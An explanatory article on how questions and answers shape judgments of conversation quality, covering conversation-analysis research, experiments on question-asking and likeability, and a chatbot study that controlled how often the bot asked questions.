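# Engagement, question-asking and unanswered questions in judging the quality of a conversation

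## What a question does in a conversation, and what engagement and coherence mean

People judge a conversation partly by whether the speakers take part in it, for example by asking questions and answering them. This now matters to chatbot developers, who need a way to tell good conversations from poor ones. They use human raters or automatic scores, and both methods draw on people's expectations of ordinary conversation, above all that a question will get an answer.

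Most of the evidence on that expectation comes from conversation analysis, the close study of recordings of everyday talk. The American sociologist Harvey Sacks helped found the field after noticing how orderly the talk was in recorded calls to a Los Angeles suicide prevention centre, according to Scientific American's *Universal Social Rules Underlie Languages*. The basic unit of analysis is the turn, which is one stretch of talk by one speaker or, in a typed chat, one message.

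### Questions and answers as pairs

Analysts use the term adjacency pair for two turns that belong together, in which one speaker opens an exchange and a different speaker completes it. Examples are a greeting and a returned greeting, an offer and its acceptance or refusal, and a question and its answer. Emanuel Schegloff, a colleague of Sacks, called the link between the two turns conditional relevance. Once someone has asked a question, an answer is due, and the asker hears the next turn either as that answer or as a noticeable lack of one. The question makes this lack noticeable, whereas many other things go unsaid in a conversation without anybody missing them.

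"Question" here means something a speaker does, whatever the grammar of the sentence. Bolden, Heritage and Sorjonen (2023), in *Introduction*, define it as a request for information about something that the other person presumably knows more about. A doctor who says "Didn't have any operations" to a patient is asking a question, while "Could you close the door?" is usually a request for action phrased as a question.

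Conditional relevance is a norm, so it can hold even where people often break it. *Sequence organization* (Kendrick, Brown and colleagues, 2020) gives four kinds of evidence for it. When no response comes, people draw conclusions about why, and sometimes complain. Askers pursue the missing response. Listeners who didn't catch the question ask for a repeat, which makes sense only if they think they should reply. And people who can't answer tend to give a reason, most commonly "I don't know".

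The team looked for such pursuits in recordings of 12 languages from 11 families and found them in every one. In a Mandarin recording, a boy asks his mother to save him the last of the milk. When she doesn't answer, he asks only that she not give it to his sister. She is still silent, so he adds a phrase that literally means "good, not good?", and she agrees. Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, has a set expression that a bystander can use to tell someone, often a child, to answer. Because the method required only a few clear examples of each pattern per language, it supports the claim that the norm exists in all twelve but doesn't show how strictly people in each place enforce it. Not every turn calls for a response. Speakers of ǂAkhoe Haiǁom, in Namibia, sometimes talk aloud for others to hear without looking at anyone, and nobody is obliged to reply.

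An answer can also come late. Enfield, Stivers and colleagues (2018), in *Polar answers*, describe silence or an unrelated reply after a question as "the pragmatic cousin of an ungrammatical sentence", but they treat a clarifying question differently. It opens a smaller question-answer pair inside the first pair. *Universal Properties of Interaction* gives the example of a customer who asks for a bottle of beer. The seller asks whether the customer is twenty-one, hears "No", and says "No" in turn. The second "No" completes the pair that the request opened, so the request was not ignored.

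### How often answers come, and how quickly

Most questions in ordinary conversation get an answer, but many do not. Stivers (2010), in *An overview of the question–response system in American English conversation*, coded 328 questions from 17 videotaped conversations in Southern California. An answer followed 76% of them, 19% got some other response, such as "I don't know", and 5% got no response. Yes/no questions got an answer most often, at 80%, compared with 68% for questions built on words such as "what" or "how".

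The 76% answer rate is best read as a minimum. Stivers counted "maybe", "probably" and indirect replies as non-answers, and her coding did not capture answers that came after an interruption or a second attempt by the asker. The mix of questions matters too, since only 43% were mainly requests for information, while nearly a third were attempts to clear up something the other person had just said and about a fifth were requests for confirmation. The sample is also small and from one region. Even so, if about one question in five goes without a straight answer among people who are getting on well, a scoring method that counts every missing answer as a fault will mark down a lot of normal conversation.

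Non-answers also tend to come later than answers. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed responses in ten languages, including Tzeltal and a language of Papua New Guinea. The average gap after yes/no questions was about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, list averages for individual languages, from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish. *Universal Properties of Interaction* reports that in all ten languages, responses took at least twice as long when the responder avoided answering or gave the opposite of the expected answer.

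Part of this result is disputed. The conversation analyst Jeffrey Robinson looked only at low-stakes questions that sought information, and found a smaller difference in speed between "yes" and "no" than the ten-language study had reported, perhaps too small for anyone to notice. Bolden and colleagues regard the matter as unresolved. Robinson's objection concerns only the speed of "no", and does not challenge the finding that non-answers are delayed.

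Listeners can take a delayed answer as a sign of reluctance. Felicia Roberts and Alexander Francis, linguists at Purdue University, played students recordings in which one person asked a favour and the other said "sure", and they varied only the silence in between. Scientific American reports that once the gap reached about half a second, students began to rate the speaker as less willing. Levinson and Torreira cite a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds, and then answers his own question with "Probably not." A typed chat mostly lacks this signal because a message can be slow for many reasons, so the reader has to judge from the words.

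Analysts describe these patterns by saying that people "prefer" answers to non-answers. *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, by Stivers and Robinson, develops this point for conversations among several people. "Prefer" here refers to how people build their turns, with answers coming promptly and non-answers coming late and with excuses, not to what they privately want. Porcheron and Sikveland found something similar in recordings of voice assistants in people's homes, where non-answers held up the exchange and a stated reason for the failure could help people recover from it.

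### Why listeners take a reply for an answer

A reply can work as an answer without looking like one. The usual explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people talk on the assumption that the other person is cooperating. He spelled out this assumption in maxims, two of which apply to questions. The maxim of Relation is "Be relevant." The maxim of Quantity, as worded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, is to be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more.

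One of Stivers's recordings illustrates the maxims. Jim, visiting friends near the former home of the basketball player Dennis Rodman, asks Roy whether he has seen Rodman. Roy replies, "He sold his place." Jim presumes that the reply is relevant to his question. It is relevant if Roy might have seen Rodman because he lived nearby, and it then implies that Roy probably has not seen him. Jim says he knows about the sale, and the conversation moves on. Under Stivers's strict rules, the reply counts as a non-answer, even though it gives Jim more or less what he asked for. Anyone who labels replies by their surface form will encounter similar cases.

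Listeners rely on Quantity to interpret a reply that gives less information than they asked for. *Universal Properties of Interaction* gives the example of asking a colleague where Dan is and hearing that he was in the street ten minutes ago. You conclude that she does not know where he is now, because if she knew, she should have said so. By the same reasoning, a listener who gets an answer to only half of a question starts to wonder why the other half is missing.

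The evidence that the maxims hold across cultures is less certain than the evidence on pairs. According to the same chapter, nobody has carried out a careful cross-language survey of the maxims. Its argument for their generality is that children could hardly learn words from adults who used them at random. Known exceptions include places where "Where are you going?" is a greeting and custom does not call for a true reply. The presumption of relevance also has a drawback, since a charitable listener may find a connection the speaker never intended, and listeners do let some evasions pass.

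### Coherence and engagement

Coherence is how well the turns of a conversation fit together into one consistent exchange, and perceived coherence is a person's rating of it. Engagement, or engagingness, is how actively a speaker takes part and how much they make their partner want to go on. Engagement ratings measure how much someone enjoyed the conversation or felt drawn into it.

A conversation can be coherent without being engaging, or the reverse. When a traveller and a clerk go through train times, every question may get an exact answer and every turn may follow from the one before, though neither person would choose to prolong the conversation. Old friends at a party may interrupt each other's stories and ask questions without waiting for the answers. They may be having a wonderful evening, but a transcript would be hard to follow.

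Questions affect both engagement and coherence. Asking one invites the partner to say more, which is a matter of engagement, and opens a question-answer pair that somebody has to complete, which is a matter of coherence. An unanswered question leaves a gap in the exchange, and the asker may feel that the other person was not paying attention. A rater who gives such a conversation a low mark could be reacting to either problem, and the mark alone is not enough to tell which.

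### One question, five replies

In an invented chat, a user is talking to a partner, who might be a person or a chatbot playing one. The partner has mentioned going to a concert, and the user asks, "How was the concert, and would you go again?" The table gives five possible replies to illustrate the differences.

| Reply | Wording | "How was the concert?" | "Would you go again?" |
|---|---|---|---|
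| Full answer | "Loud and a bit too long, but yes, I'd go again." | Answered | Answered |
| Half an answer | "The band was good, though the hall was far too hot." | Answered | Not answered |
| Change of subject | "I've been looking for a new bike all week." | Not answered | Not answered |
| Open refusal | "I'd rather not talk about last night, sorry." | Declined | Declined |
| Question back | "Why, are you thinking of getting tickets?" | Open | Open |

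The full answer completes the pair but does little to keep the chat going, and a user with nothing to add might stop there. The half answer is on topic and reads smoothly, so the gap is easy to overlook. A user who notices it may suspect that the heat has put the partner off. The maxim of Quantity leads people to make this kind of guess. After the change of subject, the user can look for a link between concerts and bicycles but will probably not find one.

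The refusal gives no more information about the concert than the remark about the bike does, but it acknowledges the question, so the user knows not to expect an answer. This acknowledgment matters when judging a whole conversation, because a question is unresolved if it has received neither an answer nor an acknowledged reason for the lack of one by the end.

The question back is the hardest reply to classify. It shows interest in the user, and it may start an inserted pair, like the seller's question about age, if the partner means to recommend the concert or warn against it depending on the user's answer. It may equally be a way of never answering, and we can tell which only from the turns that follow.

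### How researchers measure these judgments

For this reason, it matters how much of a conversation a rater sees. A turn-level rating judges a single reply, usually with the preceding messages in view, while a dialogue-level rating judges the whole conversation at once. When a reply asks a question back, a turn-level rater must guess what will follow. A dialogue-level rater can see what followed, but has to account for one missing answer in a single rating of perhaps twenty turns. Many ratings use a Likert scale, a short numbered scale such as 1 to 5.

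Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent raters give the same label, usually corrected for chance. If two raters label replies at random and each marks 76% of them "answered", they will agree on about 64% of replies (0.76 × 0.76 plus 0.24 × 0.24). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts this chance level from the observed agreement and divides the result by the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Raters who each mark 76% of replies "answered" and agree on 80% of all replies would score (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

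Researchers often compare an automatic score with human ratings using the Spearman correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings match. If people ranked the five concert replies from most to least coherent, and a program gave the same ranking but with the top two swapped, the correlation would be 0.9. Only the order counts, so a program that scored every reply far too high but ranked them as people did would still get a correlation of 1.

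## How asking questions changes what people think of the asker

People getting acquainted with a stranger tend to like the stranger more for asking them questions. The main evidence comes from Huang, Yeomans and colleagues' *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (2017), which reports two chat experiments, a survey of people who only read the chats, and an analysis of speed dates. The effect is modest, and there has been some argument over the speed-dating evidence.

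### Why a question might make someone more likeable

The proposed explanation is responsiveness, the impression that a partner understands, values and cares about what one says. Suppose a woman mentions that she is planning a trip to Canada, and the man she is talking to asks whether she has been there before. His question shows that he took in what she said. He also treats her trip as worth talking about, and by staying on the subject instead of turning to his own news, he suggests that he cares about her. If she notices, she will see him as responsive, and people tend to like responsive partners.

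A question on a new subject shows less of this, because someone who had not listened could ask it. The explanation therefore predicts that follow-up questions, which ask the partner to say more about what they have just said, will account for most of the effect on what people think of the asker. Such questions may also stand out because people talk about themselves so much. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of talk in public places such as bars and trains, where people spent about two-thirds of the time talking about personal experiences.

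### Two experiments with typed chats

In Study 1, 398 people sat in separate laboratory cubicles and chatted by text in pairs for 15 minutes to get to know each other. In each pair, the experimenters told one person to ask either at least nine questions or at most four, and to keep the instruction secret. These limits came from a pilot study in which the middle half of people asked between four and nine questions, so both instructions stayed close to normal behaviour. Afterwards, both people rated how much they liked each other on four items, such as "I liked my partner."

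Study 2A repeated the chat with 169 pairs from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. This time both people in a pair received an instruction to ask either many questions or few, chosen at random separately for each person. The table gives the averages, with all ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Study 1: many questions | Study 1: few questions | Study 2A: many questions | Study 2A: few questions |
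|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the person asked | 10.23 | 4.34 | 8.77 | 3.52 |
| How much the partner liked them | 5.79 | 5.31 | 6.02 | 5.79 |
| How much they expected the partner to like them | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.16 | 5.22 |
| Responsiveness, as rated by coders | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.69 | 4.62 |

In both studies, people liked their partner more when that partner had been told to ask many questions rather than few. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings, was 0.35 in Study 1 and 0.27 in Study 2A. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that about 60% of the time, a random person who was asked many questions would give their partner a higher rating than a random person who was asked few, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In Study 2A, the benefit of asking did not depend on how many questions the other person asked, which counts against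 the idea that people just like partners who ask about as much as they do.

The people told to ask many questions did not foresee this effect, and expected their partners to like them about as much as the other participants expected to be liked. Huang and colleagues suspect that when people imagine a conversation, they picture a single thing they might say, and that a remark about themselves comes to mind more easily than a question that depends on someone else's answer. One of the team, Alison Wood Brooks, described an extreme case in Hidden Brain's *We Need to Talk* (2025). On a blind date, she asked a man question after question for 20 minutes while he asked her nothing, and then she left. He texted her that night to say he'd had a great time.

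The evidence that responsiveness explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Research assistants who did not know what instructions anyone had received read the transcripts and estimated how responsive each person would have seemed to their partner. The team then estimated how much of the gain in liking these ratings accounted for. In Study 1 the estimate was 0.12 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.25. In Study 2A it was 0.07, with an interval whose lower end rounds to zero, and the two groups' average responsiveness ratings differed by only 0.07 points.

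Both results fit the explanation, but neither establishes it. The experimenters controlled how many questions people asked, not how responsive they were, so something else that accompanies both responsiveness and liking, such as a warmer tone, could produce the same pattern. The ratings also came from outsiders guessing the partner's impression, although the theory is about what the partner felt.

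Throughout, the team counted questions by counting the turns that contained a question mark, so two questions in one message counted once. This method agreed almost perfectly with human coders. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.95 in Study 1 and 0.97 in Study 2. The method would miss a request such as "Tell me more", which has no question mark. It also suits typed chat better than speech, where a transcriber has to decide what gets a question mark.

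### Whether follow-up questions do the work

To find out which questions mattered, six coders sorted the questions from all 368 chats into types, with three of them reading each chat.

| Type | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | "Have you ever been there before?" (after the partner mentions a trip to Canada) | 40.5% |
| Full switch to a new topic | "What do you like doing for fun?" (after the partner mentions working at a dry cleaner's) | 27.6% |
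| Mirror, returning the partner's question | "I had eggs and fruit. How about you?" | 19.0% |
| Introductory | "Hey, how's it going?" | 5.5% |
| Partial switch | "Have you been to the beach much in Boston?" (after the partner mentions hiking) | 5.5% |
| Rhetorical | "Where were they going? It's a mystery." | 1.9% |

The coders agreed well on every type except partial switches. Huang and colleagues left those and the rare rhetorical questions out of the main analysis. Of the four remaining types, only follow-up questions predicted how much the partner liked the asker. Follow-up questions were also associated with higher ratings of responsiveness, and full switches with lower ones.

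This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because nobody told the participants what kind of question to ask. Follow-ups made up 41.5% of the questions from people told to ask many, against 28.0% for people told to ask few. The team guesses that the first group drew more out of their partners and so had more to follow up on. The experiments show that asking more questions makes people more likeable, and they suggest but don't directly show that follow-up questions are the reason. A direct test would keep the number of questions constant and vary only their type.

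### People who only read the conversation

In Study 2B, 612 other people each read one of the Study 2A transcripts and rated both speakers. They liked speakers who asked many questions no more than those who asked few. They slightly preferred speakers whose partners were told to ask many questions, perhaps because those speakers revealed more about themselves. Readers of the same conversation largely agreed with one another, so careless rating is unlikely to explain why they didn't prefer speakers who asked more questions.

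The readers' indifference to questions suggests that people like a partner who is interested in them personally, since a reader has said nothing for anyone to follow up on. If questions made the asker look kind or socially skilled in general, readers should have noticed too. But the gap may also exist partly because a question spares the partner from having to think of something to say, which doesn't help a reader.

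When told to look for responsiveness in the same transcripts, the research assistants did find slightly more of it in the people who asked more questions. So outside raters who judge chatbots from transcripts may recognise a question as attentive and still underestimate how much the user enjoyed it, especially if they rate only how likeable the speaker is.

### The dispute over speed dating

Study 3 used recordings from an earlier research project. At three speed-dating events, 110 men and women wore microphones, went on 15 to 19 four-minute dates, and said after each one whether they wanted a second date. Men said yes to 57% of their partners and women to 37%.

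Huang and colleagues had 987 dates to analyse, so they built a "follow-up question detector" from the labelled questions in their chat experiments. For each of 4,209 turns, the program counted 372 common words and short phrases and recorded six other features, such as the turn's length and its position in the conversation. The team then used a statistical method called LASSO regression to select the features that best separated the four main types of question. For example, "why", "what kind" and "wow" indicated a follow-up, while "hobbies?" indicated a change of topic. On labelled questions that it had not trained on, the detector was 87% accurate at spotting follow-ups. A program that never predicted a follow-up would have scored about 56%, since 44% of the questions were follow-ups. These tests used typed chats, so the detector may have been less accurate on speech.

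Daters who asked follow-up questions at a higher rate got more offers of second dates, once the analysis allowed for women being choosier than men. The team estimated that a follow-up rate 8% higher went with about one extra offer in an evening of 20 dates. But when they controlled for how desirable each dater was overall, so that they were comparing one person's own dates with each other, they found no clear sign that people did better on the dates where they asked more. People who generally ask a lot of follow-up questions may well be attractive in other ways.

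In *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, Kluger and Malloy (2019) reanalysed the recordings and disputed several of the original paper's conclusions. They used the social relations model, a method for data in which each person meets many others. It separates what a person does with everyone, what a partner elicits from everyone, and what is specific to the pair. About a third of the variation in question-asking was due to the asker, another third to the specific pair, and a smaller part to the partner. They objected to the original paper's description of question-asking as a trait.

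The two sides' figures on this point are closer than their wording suggests, because the original paper emphasised the third of the variation that is stable for each asker, while the critics emphasised the rest. Huang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.53 between a person's question rate on one date and their average rate on the others. The expected correlation is about 0.54 if a third of the variation comes from stable differences between askers and nothing else carries over from date to date.

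Kluger and Malloy's other objections are more fundamental. In their model, follow-up questions and topic switches were so closely correlated that they were nearly interchangeable, which makes a special effect of follow-ups on these dates unlikely. Men who asked more questions tended to receive fewer offers of a second date, the opposite of what one would expect from the original paper. Kluger and Malloy also argued that offering a second date is not the same as liking someone, and that asking questions is not the same as listening.

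Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *It helps to ask*, made three replies:

- **The variables.** They said that Kluger and Malloy had tested the wrong ones and so reached wrong conclusions.
- **The method.** They said that some of the critics' analytical choices would not have been valid for this dataset even with the right variables.
- **The original findings.** They said that the critics had misrepresented the paper and ignored results in all three studies that contradicted them.

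The first two replies matter most for the finding about men. The link between questions and second dates was weak, and in the original paper it already changed with the choice of controls, so a different variable or model could plausibly reverse it. The third reply is strongest on liking, because the chat experiments measured liking directly and assigned the instructions at random. A reanalysis of the speed dates can't change those results. Follow-ups and topic switches also seemed to differ in the chats, where follow-ups went with higher responsiveness and topic switches with lower.

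However, Kluger and Malloy seem right that agreeing to a second date is a poor measure of liking. Men said yes about 20 percentage points more often than women, and few people would conclude that the women liked their partners that much less. The speed dates are best treated as weak supporting evidence, and the conclusion should rest mainly on the experiments.

### The audit and correction

The data later came under suspicion because Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, was accused of falsifying data in other papers. She has denied the accusations. Co-authors on many of her papers used a website, Many Co-Authors, to record who had handled the data. All four of her co-authors on this paper stated there that she was not involved in collecting data for any of its studies. In November 2023 one of them, Michael Yeomans, announced an independent audit that would try to reproduce every result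 from the raw data and check all five authors' work for tampering.

The journal published the outcome of the audit in 2025 as *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*. The audit found several minor errors in how the 2017 article reported some results. It did not change the substance of any hypothesis test and gave no reason to doubt the integrity of the data collection. The corrected figures are online, and some may differ slightly from those in the article.

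An audit can catch fraud and miscalculation, but only a study with new participants can show that a finding holds more widely. Study 2A was a repeat by the same team. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* (2025) provides some further support. In both of its studies, people who asked more follow-up questions had partners who replied faster, which the researchers treated as a sign of connection. That fits the finding that listeners hear a delayed answer as reluctance. But the result is a correlation, and a quick reply doesn't necessarily mean that the partner likes the asker.

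### Questions that put people off

If questions work by showing interest, a question that shows none should bring little benefit. In *Boomerasking* (2025), Yeomans and Wood Brooks studied a common example, in which someone asks a question, lets their partner answer, and then answers it too. A boomerasker might ask "How was your weekend?" and a moment later say "Mine was amazing!" Yeomans and Wood Brooks call this ask-bragging. They call it ask-complaining when the asker has bad news to share, and ask-sharing when the news is neutral, such as a strange dream.

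Young (2025), in *To improve your conversation skills, ditch 'boomerasking'*, describes the eight studies behind the paper. In the first, more than 90% of 302 people said they had boomerasked, and more than 90% said someone had done it to them. Other studies had people in the United States and Hong Kong read or watch conversations and imagine taking part. Participants found boomeraskers less sincere and less likeable than people who just talked about themselves, yet they expected their own boomerasks to be received better than talking about themselves outright. The question seems to do harm because it leads people to expect interest that the asker then doesn't show.

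Most of this evidence comes from imagined conversations, and it should be treated with caution because people who read a chat in Study 2B did not react as its participants had. The one live study followed 98 pairs of strangers who could talk about any of 12 topics. When someone boomerasked about a topic, their partner afterwards reported liking that topic less. Yeomans and Wood Brooks take this to mean that people dislike boomeraskers, but the partners were rating the topic, and someone can tire of a topic without thinking worse of the person who raised it.

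Some questions have the opposite problem of pressing too hard. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) studied how to get people to disclose things they would rather hide. A landlord can easily answer "How are the neighbors?" with "great", but will find it harder to brush off a question that assumes a problem, such as what trouble the neighbours have caused. In face-to-face recruitment meetings, questions that assumed a problem drew out more unflattering information. But when such a question concerned uncommon behaviour, people thought worse of the asker.

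Huang and colleagues expect people to like someone less if they ask a great many questions and reveal nothing about themselves. Their experiments didn't go that far, since even participants told to ask many questions averaged about ten in 15 minutes. The researchers leave open what would happen if someone asked no questions, or fifty. They also expect people to be more guarded about questions in competitive settings, such as a negotiation, than when getting acquainted.

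### Seeming to listen and listening

The explanation based on responsiveness assumes that a question accurately reflects the asker's attention. But Collins (2022) points out in *When listening is spoken* that attention is invisible, so a listener has to express it through words, tone or gestures, and people can produce all of these without paying attention.

Collins, Minson and colleagues (2023), in *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation*, tested how well speakers can tell whether their partners are listening. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap*, they ran conversations over Zoom so that they could measure and manipulate the experience of speaker and listener at the same time. Speakers overestimated how attentive their partners were, even when the partner could not hear their words and had only an incentive to act as if they could. Outside observers,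 who did not have to keep up a conversation, made the same mistake, and so did listeners who looked back at their own performance. A Harvard Kennedy School summary explains that people behave much the same whether they are listening or not.

Asking questions does not guarantee that the asker learns much. In Study 1, people told to ask many questions did not guess their partner's favourite activities significantly better than those who asked few, even though their partners liked them more. Among people given no instructions, those who asked more did guess better, so the effort of coming up with extra questions may have made it harder to remember the answers. Brockbank (2026) compared free chat, small talk and deep questions among 279 pairs and found that deep questions did not help people judge each other's personality more accurately. People learned more from partners who shared more and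 who were similar to them.

*Understanding and Cultivating Effective Listening* (2026), a review of training material, found that trainers regard follow-up questions as a way for listeners to show that they have taken in and remembered what the speaker said. A follow-up question should be harder to fake than a nod because it has to fit what the partner has said, but "Wow, what was that like?" would fit almost any story. The speed-dating detector identified follow-ups partly by stock phrases like this one, so a high count of them doesn't prove that the asker was paying attention. The askers in the chat experiments were also people, and a user may read less care into the same question from a chatbot.

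## How often a chatbot should ask questions

Huang, Yeomans and colleagues varied how many questions people asked in a typed chat. Two years later, in *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot whose question rate they could also control, and had people chat with it at six settings. People enjoyed the chats most when about two-thirds of the chatbot's replies contained a question, more than twice the rate in the human conversations it was trained on.

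The chatbot is now outdated. It was a small recurrent network, a type of program that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The study's design is still useful because it varied how often the chatbot asked questions while keeping the rest of the chatbot almost the same.

### Giving a chatbot a question rate

The network learned first from 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then from PersonaChat, a collection of about 9,000 typed conversations between crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online. Each worker received a short invented persona, with lines such as "My favorite season is spring", and instructions to get to know the other person.

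Without any control over the question rate, how often the network asked questions depended on how the software picked its words. Only 6.5% of replies contained a question when the software took the most likely next word every time, compared with 80.9% when it kept and compared 20 partial replies. To control the rate, See and colleagues used conditional training, in which the network learns to write replies that match a label.

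They recorded whether each human reply in the training data contained a question mark. Then they randomly sorted the replies into 11 equal-sized groups, labelled z = 0 to z = 10, so that no reply in group 0 had a question mark, 10% of those in group 1 did, and so on up to 100%. The network learned to predict each reply from the conversation and the label z. After enough examples, z = 7 signalled that about 70% of replies should contain a question.

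In symbols, let x be the conversation so far plus the bot's persona, and let y be the human reply, made up of the words y₁ to y_T. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the words the person wrote. It is the standard loss for this kind of network, except that the prediction may also depend on z. The team set z once per conversation rather than once per reply, so the network could place its questions where they fitted. They report that it generally placed them well.

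Raising z from 0 to 10 increased the question rate from 1.4% to 97.7%. The bot also repeated itself badly, so the team penalized any two-word sequence it had already used. Many questions need sequences such as "do you" or "what is", so the penalty lowered the question rate at z = 10 to 79.7%. The team then added a "boosted" version that applied this penalty only when choosing between finished replies, which raised the rate to 99.5%.

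They also tried weighted decoding, which needs no retraining. It adds a bonus to the scores of chosen words while the bot is writing. For questions, these were words such as "how" and "who", plus the question mark. Since the bonus is added to the logarithm of a word's probability, a bonus of 3 has the same effect as making the word about 20 times more likely. Large bonuses could produce replies like "Who? When? How?", and a negative bonus also discouraged statements that contain the chosen words, such as "I'm learning how to knit". The bonus applies to single words, but whether a reply asks a question depends on the whole reply, so the team used only conditional training when they tested question rates on people.

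### The test and its questionnaire

The full study compared 28 versions of the chatbot. Six varied how often it asked questions, and the others varied repetition, how rare its words were, and how closely its replies related to the user's last message. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each version. A worker chatted with the bot for six turns and then answered eight multiple-choice questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

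| Aspect | What the rater judged | Answers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | How much they enjoyed talking to the partner | Not at all; a little; somewhat; a lot |
| Interestingness | How interesting the conversation was | From very boring to very interesting |
| Inquisitiveness | How much the partner tried to get to know them | Not at all; some; a good amount; too much |
| Listening | How much the partner seemed to pay attention | Always ignored me; mostly ignored me; mostly paid attention; always paid attention |
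| Avoiding repetition | How repetitive the partner was | Over and over; sometimes; never (three answers only) |
| Fluency | How natural the partner's English was | From very unnatural to very natural |
| Making sense | How often the partner's replies made sense | From never to always |
| Humanness | Whether the partner was a bot or a person | From definitely a bot to definitely a human |

Inquisitiveness is the only measure on which the highest score isn't the best, because a 3 is ideal and a 4 means too many questions. The team then adjusted all the scores statistically, since some raters are harsher than others.

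### What the raters preferred

The table gives the adjusted scores for the six question settings, for the same chatbot without question control, and for human partners. The question rates come from a set of PersonaChat conversations separate from the rated chats.

| Version | Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Inquisitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.36 |
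| z = 1 | 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.47 |
| z = 4 | 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| No question control | 50.0% | 2.82 | 3.10 | 2.62 |
| z = 7 | 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.66 |
| z = 10 | 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.63 |
| z = 10, boosted | 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| Human partner | 28.8% | 3.04 | 3.32 | 2.44 |

Engagingness peaked at a question rate of 65.7%, and the best listening score among the question settings came at 48.9%. Neither figure is precise enough to be a target for developers. Each score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The highest engagingness score is only 0.11 above the next best. It is 0.25 above the score for the version that asked a question almost every time, which is better though not overwhelming evidence of a real difference. Constant questions probably made the chats less enjoyable, but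 the data don't show that a rate of 66% is better than 50% or 17%.

The evidence for a peak in listening is even weaker. The z = 4 version and the version without question control asked questions at almost the same rate, but their listening scores differ by 0.14, which is as large as the gap between z = 4 and the bot that asked almost no questions. The question rate alone therefore can't explain the higher z = 4 score, which may be due to chance.

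Repetition mattered far more than how often the bot asked questions. The original bot, which had no repetition control, asked questions in 80.9% of its replies and scored 2.29 for engagingness. The z = 10 version asked at nearly the same rate and scored 2.87. In the original bot, 47% of two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with about 1% in the z = 10 version. A user who is asked "What music do you like?" for the third time gets little from the bot's frequent questions. People in PersonaChat asked questions in fewer than three replies out of ten, and raters still found human partners the most engaging and the most attentive.

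Only 11.9% of those who chatted with the boosted version said that it had asked about them too much, although it had the lowest engagingness score of the six. A developer who counted complaints about excessive questions would have missed most of the problem. People may not connect a dull conversation with the number of questions in it, or may think it unfair to criticise a partner for showing interest.

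### The more responsive bot that seemed to listen less

A bot that ignores what the user has just said is likely to seem like a bad listener, and the original bot often did this. In an example from See and colleagues, a user says that their grandfather died last month. A suitable reply would offer sympathy and ask whether the two were close, but the bot was liable to ask, "Do you have any pets?"

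To correct this, the team used weighted decoding again, this time with a bonus for words close in meaning to the user's last message. They judged 100 examples themselves and concluded that a bonus of 5 made the bot less likely to ignore the user. But the crowdworkers rated that version 3.13 for listening, against 3.21 for the same bot without it.

See and colleagues think that the bonus made the bot take more risks with rare words, and so talk nonsense more often. Its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41. In one of their examples, produced with a bonus of 8, the bot is asked whether it often goes to get coffee and replies, "Not usually, especially when you drink latte." The reply is plainly about coffee, but a user could easily conclude that the bot hadn't understood. They suspect that crowdworkers forgive a bland, unrelated remark more readily than a relevant one that doesn't quite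 make sense.

The drop in the listening score is well within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that greater relevance brought no visible benefit than that it did harm. The drop in the score for making sense is about twice its standard deviation and deserves more weight. The listening scores probably reflected both how well the replies read and how attentive the bot seemed.

### Why the best rate may not carry over

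People in PersonaChat were told to get to know each other, so a bot that asks many questions about the other person's job or hobbies is doing the task well. See and colleagues warn that people might be less patient with incessant questions in real social life. The chats also lasted only six turns, which left little time for frequent questions to become annoying. Someone who asks an assistant to convert a recipe to metric units has not agreed to answer a series of questions about themselves.

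A more basic difficulty is that the experiment varied the number of questions but not their kind. It counted "Do you have any pets?" the same as "Were you close to your grandfather?", even if the other person had just mentioned their grandfather. In the human chats studied by Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, follow-up questions were the kind associated with being liked. Conditional training could not have targeted these, because it learned simple properties of a reply, such as whether it has a question mark, but largely failed to learn how a reply should relate to the message before it.

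Counting question marks can make newer chatbots seem more inquisitive than they are. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) analysed research interviews led by a language model. A little over half of the bot's turns contained a question, but only 4.9% of turns, or 9.1% of those with a question, asked the participant to go deeper into something they had said. Acknowledgments and restatements made up 34.1%. The bot also put two or more questions into 28.7% of its question turns, although it was instructed to ask one at a time, and participants often answered only the first.

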